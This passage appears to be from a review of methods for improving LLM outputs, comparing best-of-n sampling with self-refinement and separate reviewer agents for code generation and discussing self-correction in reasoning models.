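*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering the quality of generated code. It reviewed 628 studies, few of which gave the methods they compared equal computing budgets, and then reran ten techniques on four models with 4, 8 or 16 calls each. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several independent programs and a ranking program picks one. On measures that the ranking did not directly target, best-of-n matched or beat self-refinement, a separate reviewer agent and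 three other techniques in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. In a further test of 66 published techniques on one model, 51 improved on a single answer, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce.

The baseline's ranking relied partly on a static analyser, so Kadam's results are better evidence for independent attempts followed by an external check than for sampling alone. Feeding the analyser's warnings back to the model in a loop reduced those warnings further, but another model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower. Kadam tested code writing, and vulnerability reports can't be ranked as simply.

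The number of calls is also becoming a poor measure of cost, because reasoning models draft, check and revise their answers within a single call. Tsui found little or no difference in how well these models corrected their own mistakes and the user's. For some models, adding "Wait" had nearly the same effect as reasoning training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on the planted mistakes from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

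When a model has already revised its answer several times, a separate review adds one more revision. A fair test on current models would therefore compare a review round with longer reasoning and with a vote between independent answers, using the same number of tokens for each.
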